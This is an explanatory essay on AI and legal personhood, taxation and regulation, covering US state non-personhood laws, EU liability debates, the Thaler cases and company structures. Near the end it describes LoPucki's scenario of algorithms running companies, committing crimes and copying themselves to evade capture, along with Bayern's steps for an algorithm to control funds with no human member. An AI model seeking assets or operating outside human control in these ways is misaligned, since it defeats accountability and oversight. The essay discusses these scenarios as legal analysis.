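# State power over artificial beings: taxation, legal personhood and regulation

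## What is an artificial being in law, and what can a state do to it?

An artificial being is a made, non-biological system that acts in the world, whether or not it has experiences. This includes today's AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. It would also include a future machine with feelings or interests of its own. Governments can restrict such systems mainly by taxing them, deciding whether they count as persons in law, and regulating what people may build or must shut down. How far those powers reach depends on what an artificial being is in law. At present it is a thing that somebody owns or a service that somebody sells.

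### Natural and juridical persons

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. It can own a building, sign a lease, sue and be sued. Human beings are natural persons, whom the law recognises because they are human. A company is a juridical person, which exists because the law creates it. Companies are the usual example, but *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) also lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador.

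Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* that law constitutes juridical persons and recognises natural ones. A parliament can create or abolish a juridical person by statute, but not a river. So when a river is given legal personhood, on their account, the legal person is strictly an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains an object.

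A court can dissolve a company or look past it to the people behind it. A human being's right to life, or to freedom from slavery, does not depend on a government's policy goals in the same way. Giving a machine legal personhood through a company would not bring it closer to natural personhood, because the two statuses rest on different grounds. "Natural" also need not mean "biological". Alexander and colleagues read it as the opposite of "conventional", which in principle allows for a manufactured natural person.

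Chesterman argues that a state could grant only some parts of legal personality, and could let an autonomous trading or logistics system act on behalf of humans but not in its own name. Alexander and colleagues expect hybrids of this general kind to produce contradictions in the law, and think legislators will eventually have to choose whether artificial beings are objects, juridical persons or natural persons. Narrow permissions for software seem workable enough today, but the worry about contradictions is more serious for machines that people want to marry or name in a will.

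### Usefulness and moral worth

Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for recognising a legal person. The instrumental reason is that doing so is useful. Incorporation lets a business outlive its founders and limits what its investors can lose, and neither benefit depends on the business having feelings. Some lawyers argue similarly that making an AI system a legal person would at least give victims someone to sue when the system causes harm that no programmer, owner or user could have foreseen.

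If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which owns nothing. A legislature could require the car to carry insurance or have its own fund, but a human or company would have to pay for it, and the same insurance would work just as well if the car were not a legal person. Chesterman also points out that software already makes trades and contracts without being a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, validates these deals without changing the machine's legal status.

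The inherent reason is that the law ought to recognise some beings because their moral worth makes them deserve it. Philosophers use the term moral status, which means mattering for one's own sake, so that one can be wronged. Something can have either moral status or legal personhood without the other. A company has legal personhood, but few people think that closing one wrongs the company itself. Cruelty laws protect animals, often for the sake of their welfare, but animals are still legally objects.

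Courts have refused to recognize even chimpanzees as legal persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, sought writs of habeas corpus (orders that test whether a detention is lawful) for two of them, Tommy and Kiko. The judges accepted that the animals were intelligent but refused because rights presuppose duties, which they said a chimpanzee cannot bear. Critics replied that infants and comatose patients are still persons, though they bear no such duties either. That reply is hard to answer, and it suggests that the decisions rested on membership of the human species, a test a machine would fail whatever went on inside it.

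Chesterman argues that most legal systems could confer personality on AI now, but that none has to and all should refrain. He bases this partly on the claim that no existing AI system shows evidence of consciousness. An AI system's present legal status does not depend on whether that claim is true.

### The corporation as an "artificial being"

The theory that a juridical person exists by grant of the state goes by the name of the concession theory. Its best-known wording comes from the United States Supreme Court in 1819. Chief Justice Marshall, in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". He added that such a "mere creature of law" has only the properties that its charter confers. (Marshall's artificial being was a college. The phrase is much older than the machines it now also fits.)

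Marshall held that the state does not have complete control over an artificial being, although those words alone seem to imply that it does, since whoever creates a thing can presumably set the terms of its existence. The British Crown chartered Dartmouth, a private college in New Hampshire, in 1769. The state legislature later raised the number of trustees to twenty-one, let the state's executive appoint the new ones, and created a board of twenty-five overseers with power over the trustees' most important acts.

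Marshall reasoned that a teacher hired by private donors does not become a public official by teaching, and he saw no reason why a college should become an arm of government merely because the government had given it legal form. The charter was a contract among the Crown, the donors and the trustees. The Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, so New Hampshire lost the case.

The Court decided the case under the Contract Clause, not on the basis of Marshall's famous description of a corporation as an "artificial being". *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), a work of corporate law history, criticises earlier scholars for treating that description as a talisman. Creating a legal person does not by itself give a government unlimited power over it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) treats dissolving a corporate person as a matter of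 state discretion, but on Marshall's reasoning, a charter that is also a contract limits that discretion.

Marshall conceded that the donors had parted with their property and that no student had a vested right to complain, but he defended the arrangement the donors had made with their own money, which the trustees now represented. Nobody suggested that New Hampshire had wronged the college as one wrongs a human being. If a state today tried to rewrite the charter of a company that held an AI system, Dartmouth would help the people behind the company but not the system itself.

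Two rival theories of the corporation have different implications for machines. The aggregate theory treats a company as a group of people who agree to act as one, and an AI system contains no such group. The realist theory holds that a company develops interests and an identity of its own, which the law then recognises. A realist could apply this theory to a machine, but would have to show that the machine had interests of its own, which again raises the question of moral worth. Legislators and judges have rarely relied on realism, and in practice, as Chesterman notes, the state still decides whether to grant recognition.

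### Sophia and the "electronic persons"

If legal recognition is something a state grants, a state can grant it to a robot. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics, and Tokyo granted online "residency" to a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman dismisses both as publicity stunts and describes Sophia as essentially a sophisticated chatbot with a silicone face.

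The European Parliament made a more serious proposal the same year, though it was more modest than its reputation suggests. Existing liability rules trace harm to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it, and members of the Parliament worried that this would fail once robots made decisions on their own. The Parliament's resolution of 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study six possible solutions. Five concerned insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was to create a specific legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution placed responsibility, at least for the present, on "a human and not a robot".

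Accounts of the vote on the resolution differ. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, while EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. The resolution passed comfortably on either count, but it did not bind the Commission, which only had to give reasons if it refused to act on it.

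In April 2018 the Commission received an open letter from 162 experts who considered legal personality for robots inappropriate on both ethical and legal grounds, according to Digital Watch's *AI experts concerned about the idea of granting legal status to robots*. Mady Delvaux, the member who had written the underlying report, answered that the Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences, according to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*.

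In 2019, the Commission's expert group opposed giving such systems legal personality. CR-online's *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn., Dec 2019* (2019) records its reasoning that responsibility for the harm they cause can and should fall to existing persons or bodies. Inside Privacy's *Commission Expert Group Report on Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies* highlights the group's further point that a system with its own personality would need its own funds to meet any liability.

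A year later the Parliament dropped its own suggestion. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) said it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It added that where nobody can trace the particular decision, the law can still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, argued that the Parliament was wrong, and asked when new law becomes preferable to patching existing law.

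The EU chose to amend its existing liability rules. The revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software for the first time, so a producer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to *Software, digital products and AI*, by the law firm Wolf Theiss. The directive covers AI systems that go on the market after that date, and older ones if a later update changes them substantially (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive, so the EU now relies more on product liability law, according to *New product liability risks for AI products*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

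### Who bears a restriction

Alexander and colleagues found that, as of 2025, AI systems were legal objects in every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter, which is consistent with the European outcome. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American case about a self-driving system, concerned how to divide blame between the driver and the company. In *Garcia v. Character AI*, a Florida suit over harm from a chatbot, the chatbot could not be a defendant. The plaintiff blamed the company, and the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible.

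A restriction on today's AI is a restriction on people and companies. A tax on an AI agent's work takes money from its operator or its customers. An order to delete a model destroys an asset, and only the owner has standing to object. An agent without legal personhood can't owe tax, because paying tax is a duty and an object has no duties. A government that wants to tax what the agent earns must therefore bill a human or a company.

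A system with interests of its own would be a different case, and it is hypothetical. Alexander and Simon write that lawyers and philosophers usually cite sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the criteria for natural personhood, and judge that current language models do not meet them. If a future system did, the same tax or deletion order could wrong the system as well as cost its owner money. The fact that companies can bear a tax on AI use does not show whether the tax would be fair to a being that did the work, and the possibility of such a being gives today's chatbots no claim against a regulator.

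The table sets the three powers, or levers, against the three things they can reach.

| Lever | Earnings | Rights | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxation** | A token tax, charged on the units of text or data (tokens) that a model processes | Limited liability only for owners who pay into a compensation fund | A yearly tax on a system's capital that takes more than the capital brings in |
| **Personhood** | A system that is not a legal person cannot own a bank balance, so its income belongs to someone else | A Utah statute under which AI systems are not legal persons | Dissolution of a company that somebody set up around an AI system |
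| **Regulation** | Compulsory insurance, which the producer or owner of a robot must buy | A rule that an AI agent may act for a human but never in its own name | A ban on building self-aware or self-replicating machines |

Governments already use the powers in the personhood row. The compensation fund and the insurance duty come from the European Parliament's 2017 list. The agency rule and the ban are among the options Chesterman sets out, though he does not favour the ban. The token tax and the tax on capital are illustrations.

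"Existence" covers two very different acts, suspension and deletion. Suspension stops a system but keeps its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and its current state, so that it can resume. Deletion destroys both. For an owner, suspension is roughly like having a warehouse locked, and deletion like having it burnt down. For a being with an interest in continuing, Alexander and Simon compare suspension to quarantine or pretrial detention, and treat deletion as the end of the system.

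## Can a legislature settle by statute that an AI is not a person?

A state legislature can decide that an AI system is not a legal person under that state's law. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have each passed a version of this rule, and at least six other states have considered one. American courts already treat AI systems as objects, so these laws mostly change who could alter that position later. Ohio's bill would also declare that AI systems have no feelings, but a legislature can't settle that question of fact by voting on it.

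### Laws about rivers and animals

Representative Tammy Nichols introduced the first of these laws in Idaho in February 2022. Her list of nonpersons included AI from the start, but the debates that Liebman (2026) traces in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* were mostly about nature and farming. Nichols told a committee that groups were using personhood to block the use of natural resources, and later said that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue. Asked for examples of harm, she described an orangutan that had arrived in Florida with personhood from another country, and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were about to get workers' rights. Liebman calls the sponsors' examples apocryphal. Nichols conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood of this kind.

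The sponsor's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". People are animals, and a company is arguably an inanimate object, so she introduced a second bill, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). Under the resulting law, environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The full text in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) also preserves the status of any municipality, corporation or other entity that Idaho recognised before July 2022. This avoids the problem New Hampshire had with Dartmouth, because it leaves existing charters unchanged. The law does not define AI or specify who pays when software causes harm.

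North Dakota's lawmakers first considered a broad ban on AI personhood but settled on a narrower change to a definition. The first version of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* would have denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", to AI, nature, animals and new corporations. In *Testimony Supporting House Bill 1361*, Thomsen (2023) backed the bill on behalf of North Dakota Family Alliance Legislative Action and said that the rights in the state's Declaration of Rights belong to a "living biological person". Legislators then dropped the prohibition and instead amended the general definition of "person" in the state code to exclude AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. The definition omits Idaho's word "nonhuman", so people have to qualify as "individuals". LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *ND HB1361* (2023), records the House vote as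 85 to 5. Liebman points out that the definition only guides the reading of other statutes. A later North Dakota law could give an AI system rights by naming it.

Utah has the most thorough law. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity, including the courts, local governments and the legislature itself, to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven categories, among them AI, bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. The Utah Code defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual, or those of "a person other than an individual", such as a company, so the ban prevents AI from being recognised as either a natural or a juridical person. Because the definition includes obligations, the state apparently couldn't send an AI system a tax bill in its own name without first changing the law.

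It is less clear whether Utah's law forbids giving an AI system even one legal right. At the Senate hearing, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights without making it a person. Opponents of the law read it as forbidding any legal right, because on the dominant theory of personhood whatever holds a right is a person. On Kennedy's reading, Utah could give a future AI system a right not to be deleted while still classifying it as an object.

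### The pending bills

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review), Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, counts nine states with such laws or bills. The table gives the latest recorded stage of each.

| State | Measure | Latest recorded stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | In force since July 2022 | AI, nature, nonhuman animals, objects |
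| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 | Law since April 2023 | Similar groups, through a definition of "person" |
| Utah | House Bill 249 | In force since May 2024 | Eleven categories, including AI |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 | Passed the House in March 2026; on General Order on 21 April 2026 | AI, nature, nonhuman animals, objects |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 | Introduced in September 2025; pending in 2026 | AI only |
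| Missouri | AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act | Pending in 2026 | A declaration that AI is non-sentient; Missouri lawmakers have also used Utah's list |
| South Carolina | Bill on Utah's model | Pending in 2026 | Utah's eleven categories |
| Washington | Bill on Utah's model | Pending in 2026 | Utah's eleven categories |
| Tennessee | Bill on AI personhood | Pending in 2026 | AI personhood |

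Oklahoma came closest to joining the first three. Rost reports that its House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2. Another tracking page, Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026), lists the bill's latest stage as General Order, the list of bills awaiting a floor vote. If enacted, the bill would take effect on 1 November 2026, and BillTrack50 notes that it would not affect existing companies and municipalities.

Voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. Three months later, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill to deny legal personhood to nature and AI, opposing what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill included AI because AI was on Utah's list of things that cannot be legal persons. A vote for such a bill is therefore weak evidence of what legislators think about AI.

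### Ohio's H.B. 469, clause by clause

Representative Thaddeus Claggett's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, deals with AI at length but does not cover rivers or animals. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including by following fixed rules. A cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University pointed out that this would include spellcheck and GPS navigation (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Claggett told Evans that he planned to tighten the definition.

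The most unusual clause in Ohio's H.B. 469 declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. No AI system today has a right that depends on sentience, but the clause would block future protection of the kind cruelty laws give animals, which are not legal persons. Under the bill, an Ohio court could not act on even strong evidence that a machine suffers, and a legislature that wanted a cruelty law for machines would first have to repeal or override the clause.

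The next clause bars "any form of legal personhood". Under it, an Ohio court could not extend personhood to an AI system case by case, and an agency could not create a limited status for, say, registered trading software. The ban would also cover a status like the European Parliament's abandoned "electronic persons".

Marriage between a human and an AI, or between two AIs, would be void. Claggett drew some mockery on late-night television for this clause, which rules out little that a machine could realistically have obtained. The serious argument for it, which Evans also gives, is that a spouse may make medical or financial decisions for someone, and the clause stops software from acquiring that power over a human partner by marriage.

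The ban on company office would probably matter sooner. An AI system could not serve as an officer, director or manager, and any appointment would have no legal effect. Liebman cites some scholars who think AI systems may be better qualified than humans to act as trustees or board members. A company could presumably still follow its software's advice on every decision as long as a human held the post, so the AI would keep much of its influence without formal authority.

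H.B. 469 would also prevent an AI system from owning, controlling or holding title to property, including bank accounts, intellectual property and digital assets. Whatever the system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Three different companies could fill those roles, and the bill does not specify which of them would have the first claim.

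Under the liability clauses, the owner or user is liable for harm that an AI system causes, and a developer or manufacturer may be liable for defects. Any attempt to hold the system itself liable is void. This protects the system from claims, but in effect it would also stop the system from making binding contracts on its own account, because nobody can enforce a promise against a party that can't owe anything.

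The remaining clauses are ordinary safety regulation. Owners must supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and must report serious accidents. They can't escape liability by labelling a system "aligned". The bill is oddly lenient toward corporate groups, however. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office, that a parent company is liable for violations only if the plaintiff proves one of a few listed abuses, such as deliberately underfunding a subsidiary. Many companies could therefore still use subsidiaries to avoid liability, even though the bill is intended to stop them from using AI to do so.

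Idaho's and Utah's laws only deny personhood to a long list of things. They don't address sentience, marriage, holding company office or liability for accidents.

### Stopping companies from blaming the software

The sponsors of the newer bills talk mostly about blame. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer and worried that the operator of a self-driving car could shift responsibility for a crash onto the car. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he said the bill would keep companies from using AI "to claim legal standing". Claggett wants Ohio's courts to find the human at fault, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

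One good reason not to make AI systems legal persons is that a company could then tell its victims to collect from a machine that owns nothing. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, adds that victims could not rely on courts to hold the developer liable instead, because courts rarely hold the people behind a company liable for what the company owes.

But no American state has made an AI system a person, so companies can't use that manoeuvre today. They can instead argue that their software acted on its own, in a way that nobody at the company caused or could have foreseen. A ban on AI personhood alone doesn't prevent this defence. A judge in Idaho could agree that a chatbot is an object and still have to decide whether its maker was careless.

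As Kalantry describes California's new law, AB 316, a defendant sued over harm from AI can't plead that the AI acted autonomously. A court can apply that rule without deciding whether the AI is conscious or could ever be a person. Ohio's liability clauses would work just as well without its declaration that AI is not sentient. TechNet, an industry group whose members include several leading AI firms, objects to those clauses too, and calls them "an existential risk" for developers. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports law professor Michael Froomkin's view that it would help plaintiffs more to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules for the two are very different.

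Some sponsors also have a religious reason. Claggett told Evans that humans bear the image of God and that no machine does, however well developed. Nichols wrote to Kalantry that natural rights come from the Creator, not from algorithms. Kalantry, who also interviewed Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, concludes that the lawmakers in both states treat human genetics as the test of personhood, which lets them deny it to AI while protecting embryos.

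Corporations are the obvious difficulty for that test. Senator Michelle Stennett raised it with Nichols in 2022, and Nichols replied only that her bill would not affect corporations. The belief that only humans are made in God's image is a coherent reason to refuse machines natural personhood, but not to refuse them juridical personhood, which Idaho gives to companies without applying that test.

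### Certainty about machines that don't exist yet

Rost's main objection is that the laws have no built-in way to be reconsidered. None contains a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it, and none provides for scientific review or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent of AI systems having some form of "inner experience" within a decade. He also notes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

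Those numbers count against Ohio's declaration of non-sentience. If informed people think there is a one-in-four chance that a claim will become false within ten years, a legislature shouldn't write it into law without an expiry date. AI researchers are not specialists in consciousness, and a median can hide deep disagreement, but neither point makes certainty more reasonable. The survey is a much weaker argument against a plain ban on personhood, because a state could think that AI may one day feel pain and still prefer, for now, to have humans answer for what it does.

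Rost conflates legal personhood with consciousness when he criticises all nine states for leaving no room for uncertainty about whether AI is conscious. His criticism fits the Ohio and Missouri bills well, but it fits the enacted laws rather poorly, since the statutes in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah do not mention consciousness.

Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, treat marriage and consciousness as separate questions. They agree that nobody should be able to marry a chatbot and that today's systems are probably not conscious. But they point out that the law already stops people from marrying animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. They prefer a narrow ban on marriages to current language models, with periodic review. They also worry that Ohio's definition of AI might affect a patient with a brain implant or a veteran with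 a bionic limb. The definition is too broad, although a court seems unlikely to annul a veteran's marriage because of his prosthetic arm.

Rost suggests that Oklahoma could have added a ten-year sunset clause, or a trigger that would force legislators to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. The sponsors would give up little by adding either. If the ban lapsed, AI systems would go back to being objects under the ordinary law, and companies would still be responsible for them.

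Rost also fears that regulators will assume a statute has settled the question and stop investigating it. He cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred federal health officials from using certain funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent. The comparison is a stretch, as Rost partly admits, because the amendment restricted a research agency's funds, while the AI bills do not affect research budgets. Ohio's declaration might still discourage a state agency from asking about machine welfare, though there is no evidence yet that any of the enacted laws has done so.

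### How firmly such a law binds

These laws are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. Rost's claim that every one of them closes the question permanently is therefore legally wrong. Utah's law purports to restrain the legislature too, but a legislature that wanted to recognise an AI person could amend the restraint in the same bill. A ban in a state constitution would be much harder to remove, but none of these measures is a constitutional ban.

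The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group behind the chimpanzee cases, challenged Utah's law in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argued, among other things, that the legislature had tried to bind its successors for all time, which the Utah Constitution forbids. It quoted a former chief justice's view that a legislature able to pass irrepealable laws could alter the constitution that gives it power. This argument supports the state more than the group, because if no legislature can bind the next one, then the 2024 legislature did not bind its successors, and the law remains open to repeal.

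The group has a stronger argument about courts, which are bound by the law and can't repeal it. Judges have long developed the common law by recognising new holders of rights. The complaint cites a 1902 Supreme Court decision that treated a ship as having its own personality and being able to make contracts and be sued. The group argued that Utah's legislature had taken over a judicial function, and so breached the separation of powers, by telling judges how to rule on personhood in every future case.

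In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025), the Office of the Utah Attorney General replied that defining legal rights is a legislature's job and that the law merely wrote down an existing principle. It also argued that the plaintiffs had no standing because the law had not injured them. Someone in a real dispute over a trust for a pet, for example, would have a better claim to sue.

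According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 because it was not fit for a court to decide. The judge therefore did not rule on the separation-of-powers argument. Rost's article describes the case as pending, but Liebman cites the order of dismissal. The state probably had the stronger argument on the merits, since legislatures routinely replace common-law rules with statutes, and the complaint itself accepts that specific legislation can displace the common law.

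An AI system couldn't bring the next challenge because only a legal person can sue. The plaintiff would have to be a human or a company with something at stake, perhaps a person who had left money for a machine's upkeep. Liebman thinks judges should be less deferential in such a case. Courts have repeatedly told animal advocates to take their claims to the legislature, and the Idaho and Utah legislatures responded by forbidding those claims.

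Federal law sets another limit. Utah's definition covers only rights and obligations under Utah law, and a valid act of Congress would override a conflicting state statute. Congress could therefore create some kind of AI person for federal purposes regardless of state law. It has shown no sign of doing so. The general federal definition of "person" lists companies and partnerships but not AI, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an AI system can't be an author under the Copyright Act. President Trump called for an end to state-by-state regulation of AI in a December 2025 executive order, but SAN notes that the order did not address personhood. An executive order alone can't repeal a state statute. If Congress did act on the president's wishes, it would more likely target Ohio's safety and reporting duties than the state's marriage provisions.

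Nichols's orangutan raised the question of what happens when a being that is a person in one place arrives in another, which could matter more for machines than for apes. Idaho's law says that AI shall not be "granted" personhood, which leaves some room to argue that a court may recognise personhood granted elsewhere. Utah's law forbids both granting and recognising it. The federal Constitution requires states to give full faith and credit to one another's laws and judgments, but the Supreme Court has applied that duty more strictly to judgments than to statutes. Utah could probably ignore another state's AI personhood statute when applying its own law, but it would have more trouble ignoring a final judgment from that state's courts that an AI system owned a particular bank account. The duty does not extend to the laws and judgments of foreign countries, so Utah would owe their AI persons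 nothing beyond courtesy.

When an AI system runs a company, the legal person is the company rather than the AI. Liebman notes legal scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the state's own recognition of such "autonomous corporations". Neither Idaho's law nor Utah's mentions who may manage a company, but Ohio's bill would ban AI directors and managers.

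## Could an artificial being own property and keep what it earns?

An AI agent can't own anything under present law, so what it earns belongs to the person or company that runs it. Anyone who wants an agent to keep its earnings has to set up a company to hold them for it. American legal scholars have argued since 2014 over whether such a company could continue with no humans in it. In 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on AI-operated companies, though the bill offers the AI much less than President Javier Milei's announcement suggested.

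### Where the money goes by default

Suppose an AI agent designs T-shirts and sells $1,000 worth through an online shop, and no human looks at any of the sales. The buyers' contracts are still with the operator, because the law treats the agent as the operator's tool for trading. The $1,000 paid under those contracts therefore belongs to the operator. The operator may owe a fee to the model's developer or to the website that hosts the shop, but the agent is neither a debtor nor a creditor.

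If several companies were involved in the agent, their contracts usually determine how they divide its earnings. If the operator is a person and dies, the money passes to their heirs, or generally to the state if there are none. The agent never has a claim to it, however long it has run the shop alone.

Cryptocurrency seems to offer a way round this. A digital wallet is essentially a private key, a secret number used to sign transfers. The network checks the signature but not who or what produced it, so an agent that holds the key can receive and spend money without a bank. If the operator kept no copy of the key, only the agent may be able to move the coins.

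But someone who holds the key can control the asset without having title to it, which is a right that a court will enforce against other people. If a burglar copies a key and empties the wallet, the victim still owns the coins and can sue to get them back. The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law for American states, define control of a digital asset as, roughly, the power to enjoy nearly all of its benefit, to exclude others from it and to transfer it. Only a "person" can have this power under the amendments, so an agent with the only key would lack control in the legal sense too. Its position is a little like that of a Roman slave managing a peculium, a fund that the master owned, except that Roman law recognised the fund.

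The distinction between legal title and control matters most when something goes wrong. If a hacker drains the wallet, only the operator can sue. If a court orders the operator to hand over the coins and only the agent has the key, nobody can collect them, even though the operator has legal title.

### The Thaler cases

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, has spent years asking patent and copyright offices to accept that his machines invent and create things without him, but he never asked for a machine to own the results. He named his AI system DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing beacon, and claimed the patents for himself as the machine's owner.

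The American appeals court for patents rejected Stephen Thaler's claim that his AI system, DABUS, could be an inventor in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022, because the Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The United Kingdom's Supreme Court reached the same result later that year. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned DABUS's inventions as a farmer owns a calf born to his cow. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a larger bench reversed him in 2022. South Africa did grant a patent, though its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed an application in 2024 that named Thaler himself as the inventor and said he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention.

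The copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture that another of his systems had generated. In 2025 the appeals court reasoned that a copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author has to be something that can own property, and a machine can't. The court also noted that the length of a copyright usually depends on the author's lifespan. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so in the United States both questions are closed unless Congress changes the statutes.

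These cases complicate the default rule, because when a machine can't legally be an author, the right doesn't automatically pass to the machine's owner. Sometimes there is no right at all. The operator of the T-shirt shop owns the $1,000 but may have no copyright in the designs, so a competitor could copy them and sell them for less. A human who selects and reworks the designs would have a better claim to copyright. The court didn't decide whether Thaler himself could be the author, because he had raised that argument too late.

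### A company with no members

In a 2014 article, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out the best-known way around the default rule. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners, called "members", can write most of its rules themselves.

1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, under which the LLC must do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
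3. The human gives the LLC some money and whatever it needs to run the algorithm.
4. The human resigns, and the LLC carries on with no members and the algorithm in charge.

The LLC owns the money, but the algorithm decides how to spend it, and no shareholder can take the profits or replace the management. Bayern compared legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on. An algorithm that controls one company could form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

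The last member's resignation is the weakest step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern answered that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the act doesn't list it among the rules an agreement can't change. That is a fair reading of the text, but the act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it would be odd for one to bind a company after the last member has left. A judge could easily conclude that legislators wanted flexible companies but did not mean to permit ownerless ones. Bayern's fallback is to have two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member. A court could disregard that arrangement too. No American court appears to have ruled on either version.

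In practice, the algorithm would also have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it. The algorithm would need a human front, or it would have to keep its money in cryptocurrency and find someone willing to accept the cryptocurrency.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, takes Bayern's device seriously and is alarmed by it. He points out that an algorithm in control of a company would in effect gain the company's rights to own property, make contracts, hire lawyers, resist unreasonable searches and spend money on political campaigns. He expects such companies to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison an algorithm and it can copy itself before anyone catches it. He also thinks governments couldn't stop them, because states compete to sell company charters, a company can move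 to another jurisdiction quickly, and most American states don't know who controls the companies they charter. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

LoPucki is right that a fine or a prison sentence does little to deter a company with no human behind it. He was less convincing when he argued that algorithms could probably already run profitable businesses, since his evidence was that they had beaten the best humans at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. Eight years later, the Singapore broadcaster CNA cited experts who thought AI agents still weren't good enough to make fully autonomous business decisions. Human criminals already use anonymous companies, so the company form would make a criminal algorithm look respectable but give it few advantages over a human gang.

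Some states, including Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah, have since made algorithmic management easier by allowing a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) to become a legal entity. A DAO runs partly on software rules recorded on a blockchain, and its members often vote with digital tokens. An AI agent that holds the keys to enough tokens could decide those votes, although the tokens would legally belong to someone else. An agent could therefore come to dominate a DAO in Utah, even though the state forbids AI personhood.

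### Argentina's automated company

Milei's government sent Congress a bill for a new general companies law on 29 May 2026. Milei promoted it in the *Financial Times* as a law for "non-human corporations". According to CNA's account of the article, these companies could run without human employees, and AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". He called the Dutch East India Company a forerunner of the limited liability company and said Argentina was open for business.

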